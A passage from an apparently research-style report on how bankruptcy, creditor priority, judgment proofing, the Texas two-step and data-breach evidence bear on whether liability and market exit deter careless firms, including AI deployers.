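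Those companies' stock and bond prices fell, their bond ratings dropped, and they paid more to borrow. Their facilities then did more to prevent pollution and released less of the chemicals in question. Their releases of other chemicals didn't change, and neither did emissions at heavy polluters that were far from bankruptcy.

The ruling formally bound only courts in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but the study found effects across the country. Chen and colleagues argue that the case gave government lawyers everywhere a strategy to copy. The Department of Justice and consulting firms quickly drew attention to the ruling's national importance, the EPA adjusted its approach, and the securities of exposed companies outside the Seventh Circuit also lost value. This explanation is plausible, but if the ruling affected the whole country, no region can serve as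 an unaffected comparison, and the study has to rely on differences between heavy and light polluters.

The timing also complicates the findings, because the financial crisis became acute less than two months after the ruling. A general credit squeeze can't explain them, since the study compares heavy and light polluters that were all close to bankruptcy. But heavy polluters might have suffered more in the crisis for other reasons, which makes the results on borrowing costs harder to interpret. The results on emissions are more convincing, because a recession would probably have reduced releases of the other chemicals too.

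Two related studies suggest that lenders can act as a check on dangerous companies. In earlier work on a Seventh Circuit ruling, Ohlrogge found that lenders began writing loan agreements that let them monitor borrowers' environmental performance more strictly, and that the borrowers adopted safer practices. Aymeric Bellon studied a 1996 law that reduced lenders' liability for their borrowers' pollution. Chen and colleagues report that Bellon found more pollution, more violations and less prevention after the law passed. Lenders act to protect their own money, however, and how much they protect other people depends on who gets paid first in a bankruptcy.

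### What firms do as they approach bankruptcy

The studies above look at changes in the law. Ohlrogge instead followed 351 companies through bankruptcies that began between 1992 and early 2020, using the reports their 583 plants had to file on what they released into US waterways. Ohlrogge matched each plant with five others of similar complexity in the same industry whose owners hadn't gone bankrupt.

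Plants violated their pollution permits more often as bankruptcy approached, whereas violations should have fallen if the threat of failure made firms careful. Four years before bankruptcy, the average plant exceeded a permit limit 0.5 to 0.6 times a quarter. In the last year or two, it did so about 0.8 times a quarter, or roughly one extra violation a year. Adjusted for trends at the comparison plants, this is the 50% increase mentioned in the previous section. Serious violations, in which a plant released at least twice the permitted amount of a pollutant, rose by about 80%.

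Cutting back on pollution control saves money immediately. Ohlrogge cites a survey of 97 chemical plants, which assigned an average of 10% of their employees to managing wastewater. The penalty for cutting those jobs may not come until the owners have lost the company anyway, and it is often small. Regulators can fine a plant at most about $300,000 unless they take the case to prosecutors, and they reduce fines for companies that can't afford them. Violations rose most at the firms with the least cash and the fewest assets relative to their debts, which is consistent with the judgment-proof model.

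Violations at the same plants kept rising over several years, then fell after bankruptcy at the 59 firms that kept the same chief executive. Bad management might cause both pollution and bankruptcy, but it wouldn't easily explain these changes. Heavy fines probably didn't drive the firms into bankruptcy either, because the increase was just as large when Ohlrogge left out firms that had been prosecuted or fined more than $10,000. The plants report their own pollution, and a company at risk of bankruptcy has more reason than usual to hide violations, so the true increase may be larger.

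After the firms filed for bankruptcy, violations fell by 28% from the year before, to near their level more than four years earlier. The improvement lasted after the bankruptcy ended. Lower production doesn't seem to explain it, since water flow through the plants fell by only about 4%. Ohlrogge attributes the improvement to bankruptcy fixing some of the problems that made the firms dangerous. Bankruptcy temporarily stops creditors from collecting old debts, which frees up cash. Creditors often become the new owners, and they have more to lose than the old ones did. Penalties for new violations also rank ahead of most old debts.

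This is good evidence that bankruptcy can stop harm, but weaker evidence that market exit does. More than three quarters of the firms tracked after filing had chosen Chapter 11 reorganization, and Ohlrogge could observe improvement only at plants that kept operating. Most of the benefit seems to have come from improving firms' finances rather than closing them.

Firms that filed for liquidation increased their violations by 114% beforehand, compared with 41% for firms that filed to reorganize. Among plants whose owners filed for liquidation, those that closed within three years had increased their violations by 213%, and those that stayed open by 52%. These groups are small, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who counts on careless firms to go out of business. A plant stops discharging waste when it closes, but only after a period in which its owners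 had very little reason to be careful.

The new owner of a failed company's plant may run it better. The buyer of one bankrupt ethanol plant converted it from coal to natural gas, and the buyer of a pulp mill made repairs that earlier owners had put off. Ohlrogge found that violations fell by about a third after such sales, but could identify only 28 plants sold to existing operating companies, too few to rule out chance. The oil and gas wells that Armitage and colleagues tracked give reason not to assume that buyers are generally safer. Texas production moved to firms with better records, but the insurance rule applied to the buyers too.

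Financial distress also accounts for only a small part of pollution. Ohlrogge estimates that it increases water permit violations across all firms by 5.7% and accounts for about 1.3% of the pollutants released. These figures are small because most firms are financially healthy at any given time.

Bellon and Boualam also built a model of how distressed oil and gas firms respond to investors. In the model, broad campaigns to sell shares in polluting companies have limited effect because the companies may shrink and become dirtier at the same time. Similarly, a careless firm that loses customers could do less business but also have less money to spend on safety.

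### Contrary and mixed results

In 1989, however, Jonathan Feinstein found no evidence that nuclear power plants broke more safety rules as their credit ratings got worse. Ohlrogge points out that the law requires these plants to carry a great deal of insurance, at prices that depend on risk. That explanation would fit the results from Texas, but government inspectors also watch nuclear plants unusually closely, so the study doesn't show whether insurance or inspections kept them safe.

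A 1986 study found no relationship between airlines' profits and their safety violations, but a 1990 study found more violations at less profitable airlines. Ohlrogge suggests that profits are a poor measure of how close a company is to insolvency, which could explain why such studies disagree. This doesn't fully explain a 2012 study by Dietrich Earnhart and Kathleen Segerson, which compared companies' short-term assets with their short-term debts and found no significant relationship between that measure and environmental violations. Their result is harder to dismiss because cash was among the factors that mattered in Ohlrogge's own data.

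Researchers also disagree about whether owners of struggling firms gamble. Erik Gilje (2016) found evidence that they don't, at least in investment decisions. Lenders' restrictions may explain this, but they protect third parties only when the lenders would lose money from the same risk.

Reputation doesn't seem to fill much of the gap. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues studied public companies accused in the press of breaking environmental laws. The companies' market value fell by about as much as they later paid in penalties, which suggests that investors didn't expect them to lose many customers. Ohlrogge thinks the study may understate the damage to reputation, because penalties often arrive long after the accusation. In interviews with other researchers, managers of chemical and electroplating plants said they worried that a bad record would lead local people to oppose their permits. Some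 also said their business customers pressed them to stay clean. So customers do sometimes act on behalf of strangers, especially when those customers are large companies with reputations of their own to protect.

### How far the evidence applies to AI deployers

The Bestfoods result probably carries over best to AI, because it depends on how companies limit their losses rather than on anything particular to chemicals. A large company could put a risky AI product in a subsidiary with little money, just as a manufacturer can with a factory. If the parent doesn't have to pay for the subsidiary's accidents, it has less reason to fund testing and monitoring. However, the 5–9% rise in toxic emissions is not a reason to expect AI accidents to rise by the same percentage.

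Some of the behaviour of firms near bankruptcy should also carry over to AI deployers. A deployer that is running out of cash can lay off the people who review its system's decisions, much as a factory can cut its wastewater staff. Either cut saves money immediately, though the harm may come later. The temptation could be greater for an AI start-up, because many start-ups are short of money from the beginning and have no long period of financial health to return to.

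A major difference between factories and AI deployers is measurement. Many American factories have to report what they release, and managers who falsify the reports can go to prison. Most AI deployers have no similar duty to count their systems' errors. Liability is therefore likely to deter them less, and it would be much harder to notice if a deployer neglected safety as it approached bankruptcy.

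Texas enforced its rule by refusing to renew the licence of any driller that didn't provide a bond or insurance, and a driller couldn't legally operate without a licence. Most companies can start using an AI system without asking for permission, so a similar insurance rule would need some other way to find them and stop those that didn't comply. A careless driller forced out of Texas also couldn't take its wells to another state, whereas an AI company might be able to serve the same customers from abroad.

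The recovery after bankruptcy may be the finding that applies least to AI deployers. Factories are valuable, so creditors have a reason to take them over, keep them running and avoid new penalties. A small deployer that rents its model may own little beyond some code, a customer list and a few contracts. If any lenders it has don't think the business is worth saving, it will probably close. In Ohlrogge's data, violations had risen most at the plants that closed.

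The victims in these studies were mostly strangers to the firms that harmed them, whereas many AI errors hurt a company's own customers. This difference favours the argument for market discipline, because some deployers face pressure from customers that a factory upstream of a town does not.

The pollution studies also deal mainly with frequent, fairly small violations. Their closest evidence on serious accidents is the fall in Texas blowouts, and even a blowout usually affects one site. We can't infer from these studies how a firm would act if its AI system had a small chance of causing harm far exceeding the firm's assets.

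## What injured people recover from a bankrupt firm

When a careless firm closes, the people it injured still have medical bills and lost wages. How much they recover depends on what the firm still owns, how much it owes to others, and where injury victims rank among its creditors.

### The order of payment

Lenders with a claim on a particular asset collect from it first. The remaining money pays the costs of the bankruptcy, such as lawyers' fees, and then a few debts that Congress has favoured, including some unpaid wages and taxes. Everyone else the firm owes shares the rest in proportion to their claims. The owners get something only if money is left after that.

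Injury victims usually belong to this last group of creditors, along with suppliers and landlords. Unlike victims, suppliers can insist on cash or charge extra for the risk. Listokin (2008) points out in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy?* that the size of the injury fixes a victim's claim, and that the firm can still pledge its assets to a new lender afterwards. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki 1996) also notes that banks lending to small companies routinely make the owners guarantee the loan personally, so limited liability protects the owners from victims but not from the bank.

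Suppose an AI company fails after its software causes $20 million of harm to strangers. Everything it owns sells for $10 million, and it has no insurance.

| Creditor | Claim | Payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, with a claim on all assets | $6 million | $6 million | 100% |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| Favoured wages and taxes | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 100% |
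| Injury victims | $20 million | $2 million | 10% |
| Suppliers | $5 million | $0.5 million | 10% |

If the bank had lent without security, it would have shared the firm's assets with the victims and suppliers. Each would have received about 27% of their claims, or $5.5 million in total for the victims. Some legal scholars want to go further and have victims paid before the bank. In this example, the victims would then get about $9 million and the bank nothing, so a bank would have good reason to ask about safety before lending. *The Essential Structure of Judgment Proofing* (LoPucki, 1998) reports the standard objection to such reforms, that companies would find ways around them.

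Insurance can help victims more than higher priority among creditors. If the company had $5 million of liability cover, victims would collect that sum from the insurer and share in the company's assets for their other $15 million in claims, recovering about $6.9 million in total.

Bankruptcy does have an advantage over ordinary lawsuits when money is short. Suppose the $20 million consists of 20 claims of $1 million each, and only $2 million is available to pay them. If everyone sued separately, the first two people to win and collect would get everything, and the other 18 would get nothing. Bankruptcy halts the separate lawsuits and pays all 20 people $100,000 each. *Bankruptcy as Bailout* (Macey and Salovaara 2019) describes a widely held theory that the main purpose of bankruptcy law is to solve this problem. Bankruptcy can also save a business that is worth more whole than in pieces,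 which leaves more to share.

### What claimants have received in large cases

The longest record of what injured people recover from bankrupt firms comes from asbestos. Many companies that had made or sold it went bankrupt and set up trusts to pay people with asbestos diseases. A trust gives each claim a value, based largely on the disease, and then pays a set percentage of that value. The trustees choose the percentage by comparing the trust's assets with the total value of the claims they expect over its life. A trust with $700 million that expects $10 billion of claims can pay 7%.

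The Celotex Asbestos Trust pays claims against a maker of roofing and building products that filed for bankruptcy in 1990. In June 2023, the trust set its payment rate at 7%, so a claim valued at $100,000 brings $7,000. That rate is towards the low end. A RAND Corporation survey of the largest trusts in 2010 found a median of 25% and a range from about 1% to 100%. Workers often breathed asbestos from several companies' products and can claim from several trusts, so one trust's rate understates the total they receive.

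Governments also compete with other creditors when they try to recover clean-up costs from a bankrupt firm. The US government made multibillion-dollar claims in the bankruptcies of the chemical companies Lyondell and Chemtura and the mining company Asarco. It settled for about $250 million from Lyondell, about $26 million from Chemtura and $1.79 billion from Asarco. The gap between the claims and the settlements probably exaggerates the shortfall, because a government's opening claim is often an estimate and other polluters may share responsibility for the same sites. Still, taxpayers or neighbours bear any clean-up costs that nobody else pays.

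Takata, a Japanese company, supplied many carmakers with airbags whose inflators could explode and spray metal at the people inside the car. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States, agreed to pay $1 billion, and went bankrupt a few months later. The plea agreement set aside $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers, and the remaining $25 million was a fine. A competitor bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion, and much of the money for the carmakers came from that sale.

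People injured by Takata's airbags could also sue the carmakers, many of which were rich enough to pay. Someone harmed by a small AI deployer might likewise have a claim against the provider of its model, though it is less clear that courts would hold the provider liable. Tens of millions of Takata's inflators were still in cars after Takata failed, and carmakers had to go on replacing them for years.

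### People whose injuries appear later

Asbestos diseases can take decades to develop. Someone who will fall ill in 20 years has no diagnosis to put on a claim form today, and no reason to hire a lawyer. If a bankruptcy pays out all of a company's money now, nothing will be left for that person.

Johns-Manville, once the largest asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Its reorganization plan gave a trust $869 million in insurance money, cash and other short-term assets; bonds with a face value of $1.8 billion; and up to 80% of the reorganized company's shares. The trust opened in 1988 and had almost run out of money within about two years, because it had paid nearly everything to people who were already ill. After the trust was reorganized, it offered 10% of a claim's value, and it now pays about 5%.

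Congress wrote a version of the trust arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, but only for asbestos. A court appoints someone to represent future claimants, and the trust must be able to pay them on much the same terms as current claimants. The payment percentages are so low because the trust has to keep money for these later claims. If a trust has $10 million and expects 50 claims of $1 million now and 50 more later, paying the first group 20% would leave nothing for the second, so it pays everyone 10%.

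Many AI errors will become apparent much faster than asbestos injuries did, such as when an agent deletes a client's files. But a flawed diagnostic tool could miss early cancers that nobody discovers for years, and a small deployer that liquidates in the meantime is unlikely to leave a trust to compensate the patients.

### The argument over "The Death of Liability"

A company may lack the money to pay injured people because its business went badly, but LoPucki argued in 1996 that companies were increasingly creating this shortage on purpose. He compared liability to a poker game in which players can win without putting their own chips in the pot. A company can pledge its assets to lenders, keep its valuable property in one entity and its dangerous work in another, or sell its assets and rent them back.

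LoPucki's most extreme example is an imaginary "Zero-Asset Exxon". The oil company sells everything it owns, leases it all back and gives the cash to its shareholders. It keeps pumping oil, but the victims of a spill could collect nothing. LoPucki thought such arrangements had been rare because they required laborious record-keeping, and that computers were making them cheap. As more large companies adopted them, he expected competition and weakening social norms to push the rest to follow.

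James White replied in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998) with financial data on almost all American public companies. Their secured debt, ratios of assets to liabilities, and insurance showed that LoPucki's story was, in White's word, "fictional". White set aside private companies because he thought few of them could cause enough injury to create a serious social problem. That assumption looks less safe for AI companies such as the legal-advice start-ups that Amir and colleagues describe, which would not appear in data on public companies.

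Schwarcz (1999), in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, disputed the economic case for judgment proofing. A company that sells its assets to an unrelated buyer gets cash of equal value, so its victims lose nothing from the sale itself. They lose only if the company then pays the cash out to shareholders, which can bring taxes, bad publicity and legal trouble for the people responsible. Schwarcz conceded that deals between related companies are more tempting, because the same owners control both sides, but argued that existing law already restricted them well enough.

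One such law lets courts reverse a fraudulent transfer, which is one that a company made to keep assets from its creditors, or made for too little in return when it couldn't pay its debts. This law helped Asarco's creditors. A court found that Asarco's parent had fraudulently taken a valuable stake in a Peruvian copper company from it, and the resulting multibillion-dollar judgment helped persuade the parent to fund a plan that paid creditors the full amounts they had settled for. But the federal bankruptcy rule covers only transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, though state laws often reach further back. Listokin notes that the federal rule also exempts transfers made for reasonably equivalent value.

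Listokin ran the most direct test of LoPucki's secured-debt strategy, in which companies use secured loans to put lenders ahead of victims. If companies do this, those facing the most lawsuits should have the most secured debt. In data on 5,592 publicly traded manufacturers, they generally had less than the others.

| Group | Secured debt as a share of all debt | Secured debt relative to physical assets |
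|---|---|---|
| Firms without unusual injury risk (4,733) | 31% | 18% |
| Cigarette makers (10) | 11% | 12% |
| Firms with large asbestos liabilities (6) | 15% | 18% |
| Other high-risk industries (156) | 24% | 21% |

Listokin identified the last group by searching legal databases for industries whose names often appeared near the phrase "products liability". The share of secured debt was still lower after adjusting for other differences between firms. Listokin suggests that a company with sound products and many old injury claims wants to reorganize, while secured lenders tend to prefer a quick liquidation.

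The result is good evidence against one strategy among large manufacturers, but the asbestos and cigarette groups contain very few firms. The second measure is less favourable to Listokin's conclusion, because asbestos firms had pledged as much relative to their physical assets as ordinary firms had, and firms in the other high-risk industries had pledged slightly more. Firms may also change their borrowing late. Ohlrogge cites a 2019 study by Barry Adler and Vedran Capkun in which companies used more secured credit as they approached bankruptcy.

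Listokin also inferred that if companies don't use secured debt, a simple way to avoid paying victims, they are unlikely to try anything more elaborate. Coal companies and some of the country's largest manufacturers have since tried more elaborate methods.

### How coal companies shed their obligations

Federal law requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine and to pay for retired miners' health care. Macey and Salovaara used securities filings and reorganization plans to trace these obligations at four of the largest producers. Between 2012 and 2017, the companies used bankruptcy to shed about $5.2 billion of these obligations, of which $3.2 billion was for retirees and $1.9 billion for the environment. This was 22% of all the debt the bankruptcies cancelled.

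The companies moved many of the obligations into underfunded subsidiaries and then spun those subsidiaries off as separate businesses. Peabody Energy, for example, spun off Patriot Coal in 2007, and Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015. When the spun-off companies failed, the original owners were free of the obligations without defaulting on their own lenders.

This is close to what LoPucki predicted, and it happened despite laws meant to make the companies pay. Macey and Salovaara think many of the tactics were illegal, which would partly support Schwarcz's view that the law already forbids them. But a prohibition doesn't help retirees if courts approve the plans anyway.

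The coal cases also complicate two findings from the pollution studies. Ohlrogge found that firms complied better with water permits after they reorganized. The coal companies also kept mining after they reorganized, but with fewer duties for the damage they had already done. Macey and Salovaara conclude that liquidation is better when a reorganization would let a company escape its regulatory obligations. Bonds worked well in Texas, but they help victims only if they are large enough. In Kentucky, the bonds of bankrupt coal companies covered 52.8% of the cost of restoring the land.

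Few AI companies today are in a similar position, because coal is an old and shrinking industry whose debts had built up over decades. A large AI company could still spin off an unprofitable product together with the lawsuits over it.

### The Texas two-step

A company can use a newer method even when it isn't in financial trouble. Texas law allows a company to split in two and choose which assets and debts go to each resulting company. The company puts its injury claims into one and nearly everything else into the other, and the one with the claims then files for bankruptcy. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* describes this as the reverse of older strategies, which aimed to keep valuable assets out of bankruptcy.

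The paper and building-products company Georgia-Pacific did this in 2017, moving its asbestos claims to a new company called Bestwall. Ward and Smith's *The Fourth Circuit's 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions* explains that Georgia-Pacific kept most of the operating assets and promised to fund both the bankruptcy and any trust for victims. Claimants can still reach Georgia-Pacific's money in principle, but the bankruptcy halts their lawsuits while the parent operates as usual and can wait for a cheaper settlement.

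Bestwall's claimants argued that a company able to pay its debts has no place in bankruptcy court. In August 2025, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region that includes North Carolina, held that the bankruptcy court had jurisdiction whether or not Bestwall was in financial distress (Fourth Circuit, 2025). The full court voted eight to six not to reconsider the decision. Judge Robert King dissented, calling the bankruptcy a sham. The claimants then asked the Supreme Court to hear their challenge, Wittenberg reported in February 2026 (*Bestwall Claimants Urge High Court To Hear Ch. 11 Challenge*).

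That month, the Fourth Circuit also refused to let a claimant sue outside the bankruptcy of DBMP, which holds the asbestos claims against the building-products maker CertainTeed. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* concludes that individual claimants in the region now have little chance of reaching trial. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*, the bankruptcy judge has called for a trial, six years into the case, on whether DBMP's creation was a fraudulent transfer. *The asbestos Texas two-step* (Weston 2026) reported in September that North Carolina's two-step cases had frozen tens of thousands of cancer claims, some of them from people who were dying.

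Johnson & Johnson had less success. Tens of thousands of people say that its talc products gave them cancer, which the company denies. In 2021, it moved the claims into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which it promised to fund and which then filed for bankruptcy. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress. The funding promise, which was supposed to protect claimants, had left LTL with too much money to qualify. A second attempt failed on the same ground a few months later.

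The company tried again in Texas with a subsidiary called Red River Talc, which offered about $9 billion. In March 2025, Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan and dismissed the case. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains that it would have protected companies that weren't bankrupt from lawsuits by people who hadn't agreed to the plan. The Supreme Court had barred this in 2024 in the case of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. According to ABI, the judge also found that thousands of creditors had too little time to vote.

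Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced that it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts, where it had won 16 of 17 ovarian cancer trials in 11 years, and would reverse about $7 billion that it had reserved for the bankruptcy settlement. In July 2026, it agreed to pay $5.5 billion if at least 95% of the remaining claimants accept (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*). *Johnson & Johnson agrees to pay $5.5B to settle talc lawsuits* (Revell, 2026) puts the number of lawsuits at about 76,000, so the settlement would average roughly $72,000 per lawsuit before lawyers' fees.

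At first sight, the claimants would have done better in bankruptcy, as some defenders of the method would expect. Casey and Macey (2024) argue that bankruptcy can leave both sides better off because it brings every claim into one court and binds both people who hold out for more and those who will fall ill later, so the company pays extra for a final settlement. After Judge Lopez's ruling, the representative of Red River's future claimants warned that dismissal would make it harder for them to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

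But the two sums aren't directly comparable. The $9 billion was also meant for people who aren't ill yet. The week before the 2026 settlement, a federal judge had ordered the claimants to show why their cases should continue, after their witnesses couldn't directly link the talc to cancer. That must have weakened their bargaining position, whichever court they were in.

*Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts* compares bankruptcy with the usual American procedure for handling thousands of similar lawsuits together. It accepts that bankruptcy can be suitable for mass injuries, but argues that claimants are unlikely to do better in bankruptcy when the company has enough money to pay them all. The case for bankruptcy is much stronger when the company can't pay everyone and claimants would otherwise race to collect before the money runs out.

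Among AI companies, the two-step matters mainly to large ones facing thousands of similar claims, such as a major model provider whose product has injured many users. The $10 million deployer has no use for the two-step, because its victims couldn't collect much from the company even without it.

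## Data breaches

Data breaches provide the closest large body of evidence on digital harm to outsiders. A company that stores personal data decides how much to spend on protecting it, but if thieves steal it, much of the loss falls on the people it describes, who may never have dealt with the company. The credit bureau Equifax, for instance, sells lenders reports on people who didn't choose to be in its files. All 50 US states now require companies to disclose breaches, so researchers have thousands of cases to study.

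### What the breached company loses

Most estimates come from event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from wider market movements. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) covers 307 attacks on 224 US companies between 2005 and 2017. Shares fell by an average of 0.8% over three days in the 165 attacks for which the market reaction was measured. The average fall was 1.1% when attackers took financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers, but the study found no clear fall when they took only other data.

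Investigations, lawsuits and fines accounted for less than 7% of the $24 billion in market value lost after 21 attacks with known costs. Investors may also have expected customers to leave or more attacks to follow. That would be stronger evidence of market discipline than the pollution cases, in which companies lost about as much value as they later paid in penalties. A shop that loses card numbers harms its own customers, whereas a polluting factory harms neighbours who usually aren't its customers. However, the total includes only attacks after which the share price fell. Share prices often move by a percent or so in three days for unrelated reasons, so leaving out the rises exaggerates the loss.

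Newer studies disagree about whether cyber incidents reduce share prices on average. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) examined 167 incidents at 73 companies from 2012 to 2022 and found that share prices fell by 0.7–0.9%, similar to earlier findings. But many of the companies were technology firms whose shares tend to move together, so the incidents provide less evidence than 167 unrelated events would. Once the study corrected for this and for the extra volatility around an incident, the average fall was no longer statistically significant. For data breaches alone, the fall was 1.3%, but this result was only weakly significant. The average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion and the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total loss.

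In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) used a larger sample of 776 incidents over the same years. They put the average loss at $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. They also found that a company's first attack costs it more than later ones, whereas Kamiya and colleagues found that a repeat attack within a year costs an extra 2.5% of market value. This disagreement matters for deterrence because a company has less reason to fix what caused its first breach if investors react less to the second.

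Small companies may suffer much more. Since 2023, US public companies have had to report serious cyber incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 of these reports. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.5% between the day before the report and five trading days after it, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.4%. Only 24 of the reports came from small companies, and Block didn't adjust for movements in the wider market, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Event studies provide the least evidence about the companies most likely to fail, because private companies have no share price and Maréchal and colleagues left out companies worth less than $300 million.

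Most cyber incidents have small direct costs for the company affected. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes a study of about 12,000 incidents by the economist Sasha Romanosky. The typical breach cost the company about $200,000, roughly its annual spending on information security, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. A few very expensive breaches raise the average to about $6 million. Romanosky concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to invest more in security, but also suggested that they may already be spending the right amount. That would follow only if the company's costs were close to the total cost of the breach, including costs to everyone else.

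### Whether customers leave

In 2014, thieves took 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain in the United States. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, reasoned that angry customers could leave most easily where its rival Lowe's had a store nearby. They compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, over the 20 weeks around when the breach was disclosed.

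Sales moved similarly in the two groups. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 16%, but the estimate for customer visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The comparison would miss any loss that was the same in both groups, such as one caused by customers everywhere putting off a new kitchen. Still, it is fairly good evidence that few people switched to the competitor.

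Hydari and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of a retailer that suffered a breach in only one of its sales channels. Customers spent less through that channel but moved to another of the retailer's channels, and the effect faded with time.

The usual counterexample is Target, from which thieves took the data of 70 million customers in late 2013. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* reports that the company's operating profit then fell by nearly 30%, from $5.52 billion to $3.94 billion, and attributes the fall to lost customer traffic, the cost of responding and money set aside for lawsuits. Some of the fall probably came from Target's heavy losses on its new stores in Canada. Even if the breach caused all of it, Target still made almost $4 billion.

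At the companies Kamiya and colleagues studied, sales growth fell by about 3 percentage points after attackers took financial information, mostly at large firms and retailers, though this result is only weakly significant. Credit ratings dropped by about a third of a notch. The companies also seem to have learned from the breaches, but only after the data was taken. Their boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the firm, and chief executives received less of their pay as bonuses.

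There is little sign that breaches move business to safer firms. If investors had expected customers to switch, shares in the breached company's competitors should have risen. They fell by an average of 0.4% over three days, perhaps because investors thought the competitors were vulnerable too.

### What everyone else loses

Criminals can use stolen data to spend from someone's bank account, borrow in their name or threaten to publish their secrets. In a survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2023), 23.9 million Americans said they had been victims of identity theft in 2021. More than half lost money, $16.4 billion in total, and a tenth were severely distressed. But 56% needed a day or less to sort out the resulting financial problems, according to NCJA's *Nearly One-Tenth of U.S. Population Were Identity Theft Victims in Year*. The number of cases may be growing. The Federal Trade Commission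 received 1.36 million identity theft reports in 2025, 31% more than the year before, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

Banks and shops absorb much of the loss. In 2005, thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim, but the victims themselves lost an average of only $422. Banks can recover some of their losses because they have lawyers and long-standing contracts with the shops that lose card numbers. Individuals are in a much weaker position to recover theirs, and they usually can't tell whom to blame.

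In an FTC survey from the 2000s, 56% of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had got their information. Identity theft is more common among people whose data was in a known breach. NCJA's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data* reports that 24% of victims in 2021 had received a breach notice in the past year, compared with 11% of other people. But a notice doesn't prove that the breach led to the theft. If five companies have each lost the same person's Social Security number, and each is equally likely to be the thief's source, then each has a 20% chance of being responsible, while a civil court normally requires more than 50%.

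Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, avoided this problem by estimating the total rise in identity theft after very large breaches instead of tracing individual cases. They combined records of breaches with six national surveys, covering 41,091 victims between 2008 and 2021. They counted stolen money, lost time and the cost of medical care for distress. Identity theft rose one to two months after a very large breach. They used that rise to calculate a low estimate of each breach's cost to victims, and a projection of longer-term harm to calculate a high estimate.

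Even the low estimate for the Target breach was 16 times what the company paid in settlements, and for the breach at the payment processor Heartland it was 5 times. Equifax, which lost the records of 147 million people in 2017, came closer to paying in full. Its settlement was worth up to $700 million, compared with a low estimate of $264 million and a high estimate of $1.72 billion. These figures are rough because the surveys took place two to four years apart. Alkarmi and colleagues filled in the missing months by assuming smooth change, which makes it harder to link a rise to a particular breach.

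The harm per record may have been lower at Equifax partly because criminals already had so much personal data that another copy added less. If so, earlier companies' carelessness reduces the additional harm from each new breach, and the next careless company can fairly say that it made little difference. That weakens the incentive to protect data, even though the people whose records are held are no safer.

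### Whether disclosure laws help

California's disclosure law took effect in 2003, and every other state had passed one by 2018. Lawmakers hoped that people who received a notice would protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their name. They also hoped that fear of bad publicity would make companies spend more on security. This second hope is a version of the market-exit argument in which the government supplies the information that customers lack.

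States adopted breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that didn't yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version put the reduction at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The complaints don't show which thefts came from breaches, so the researchers had to infer the effect from changes in the total.

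In that earlier version, Romanosky and colleagues found no added benefit from stricter laws. They also found no sign that the effect grew over time, which it should have if companies were steadily improving their security. They describe how little people did with the notices. After thieves obtained 163,000 people's records from the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of them took up free credit monitoring. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notice.

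Later results are mixed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found that the laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches. Those counts are hard to interpret because a disclosure law reveals breaches that companies would previously have kept quiet. But the study also found no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data, which increased disclosure explains less easily.

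*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates the effects of different parts of these laws. A basic duty to notify the people affected reduced identity theft reports by only about 3–5%. Making companies notify state regulators as well reduced reports by about 10%, as did applying the rules to encrypted data. Requiring notices even for low-risk breaches raised reports by about 5%, possibly because people who receive too many notices stop reading them. Kesari concludes that market mechanisms alone are unlikely to deter breaches, and that regulators matter because they investigate and recover money for consumers.

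All these studies measure harm narrowly. Most victims never complain to the government, and a breach notice may prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored. Complaints about identity theft also leave out blackmail, humiliation and the fear that a medical secret will surface at work.

### Breached companies that did fail

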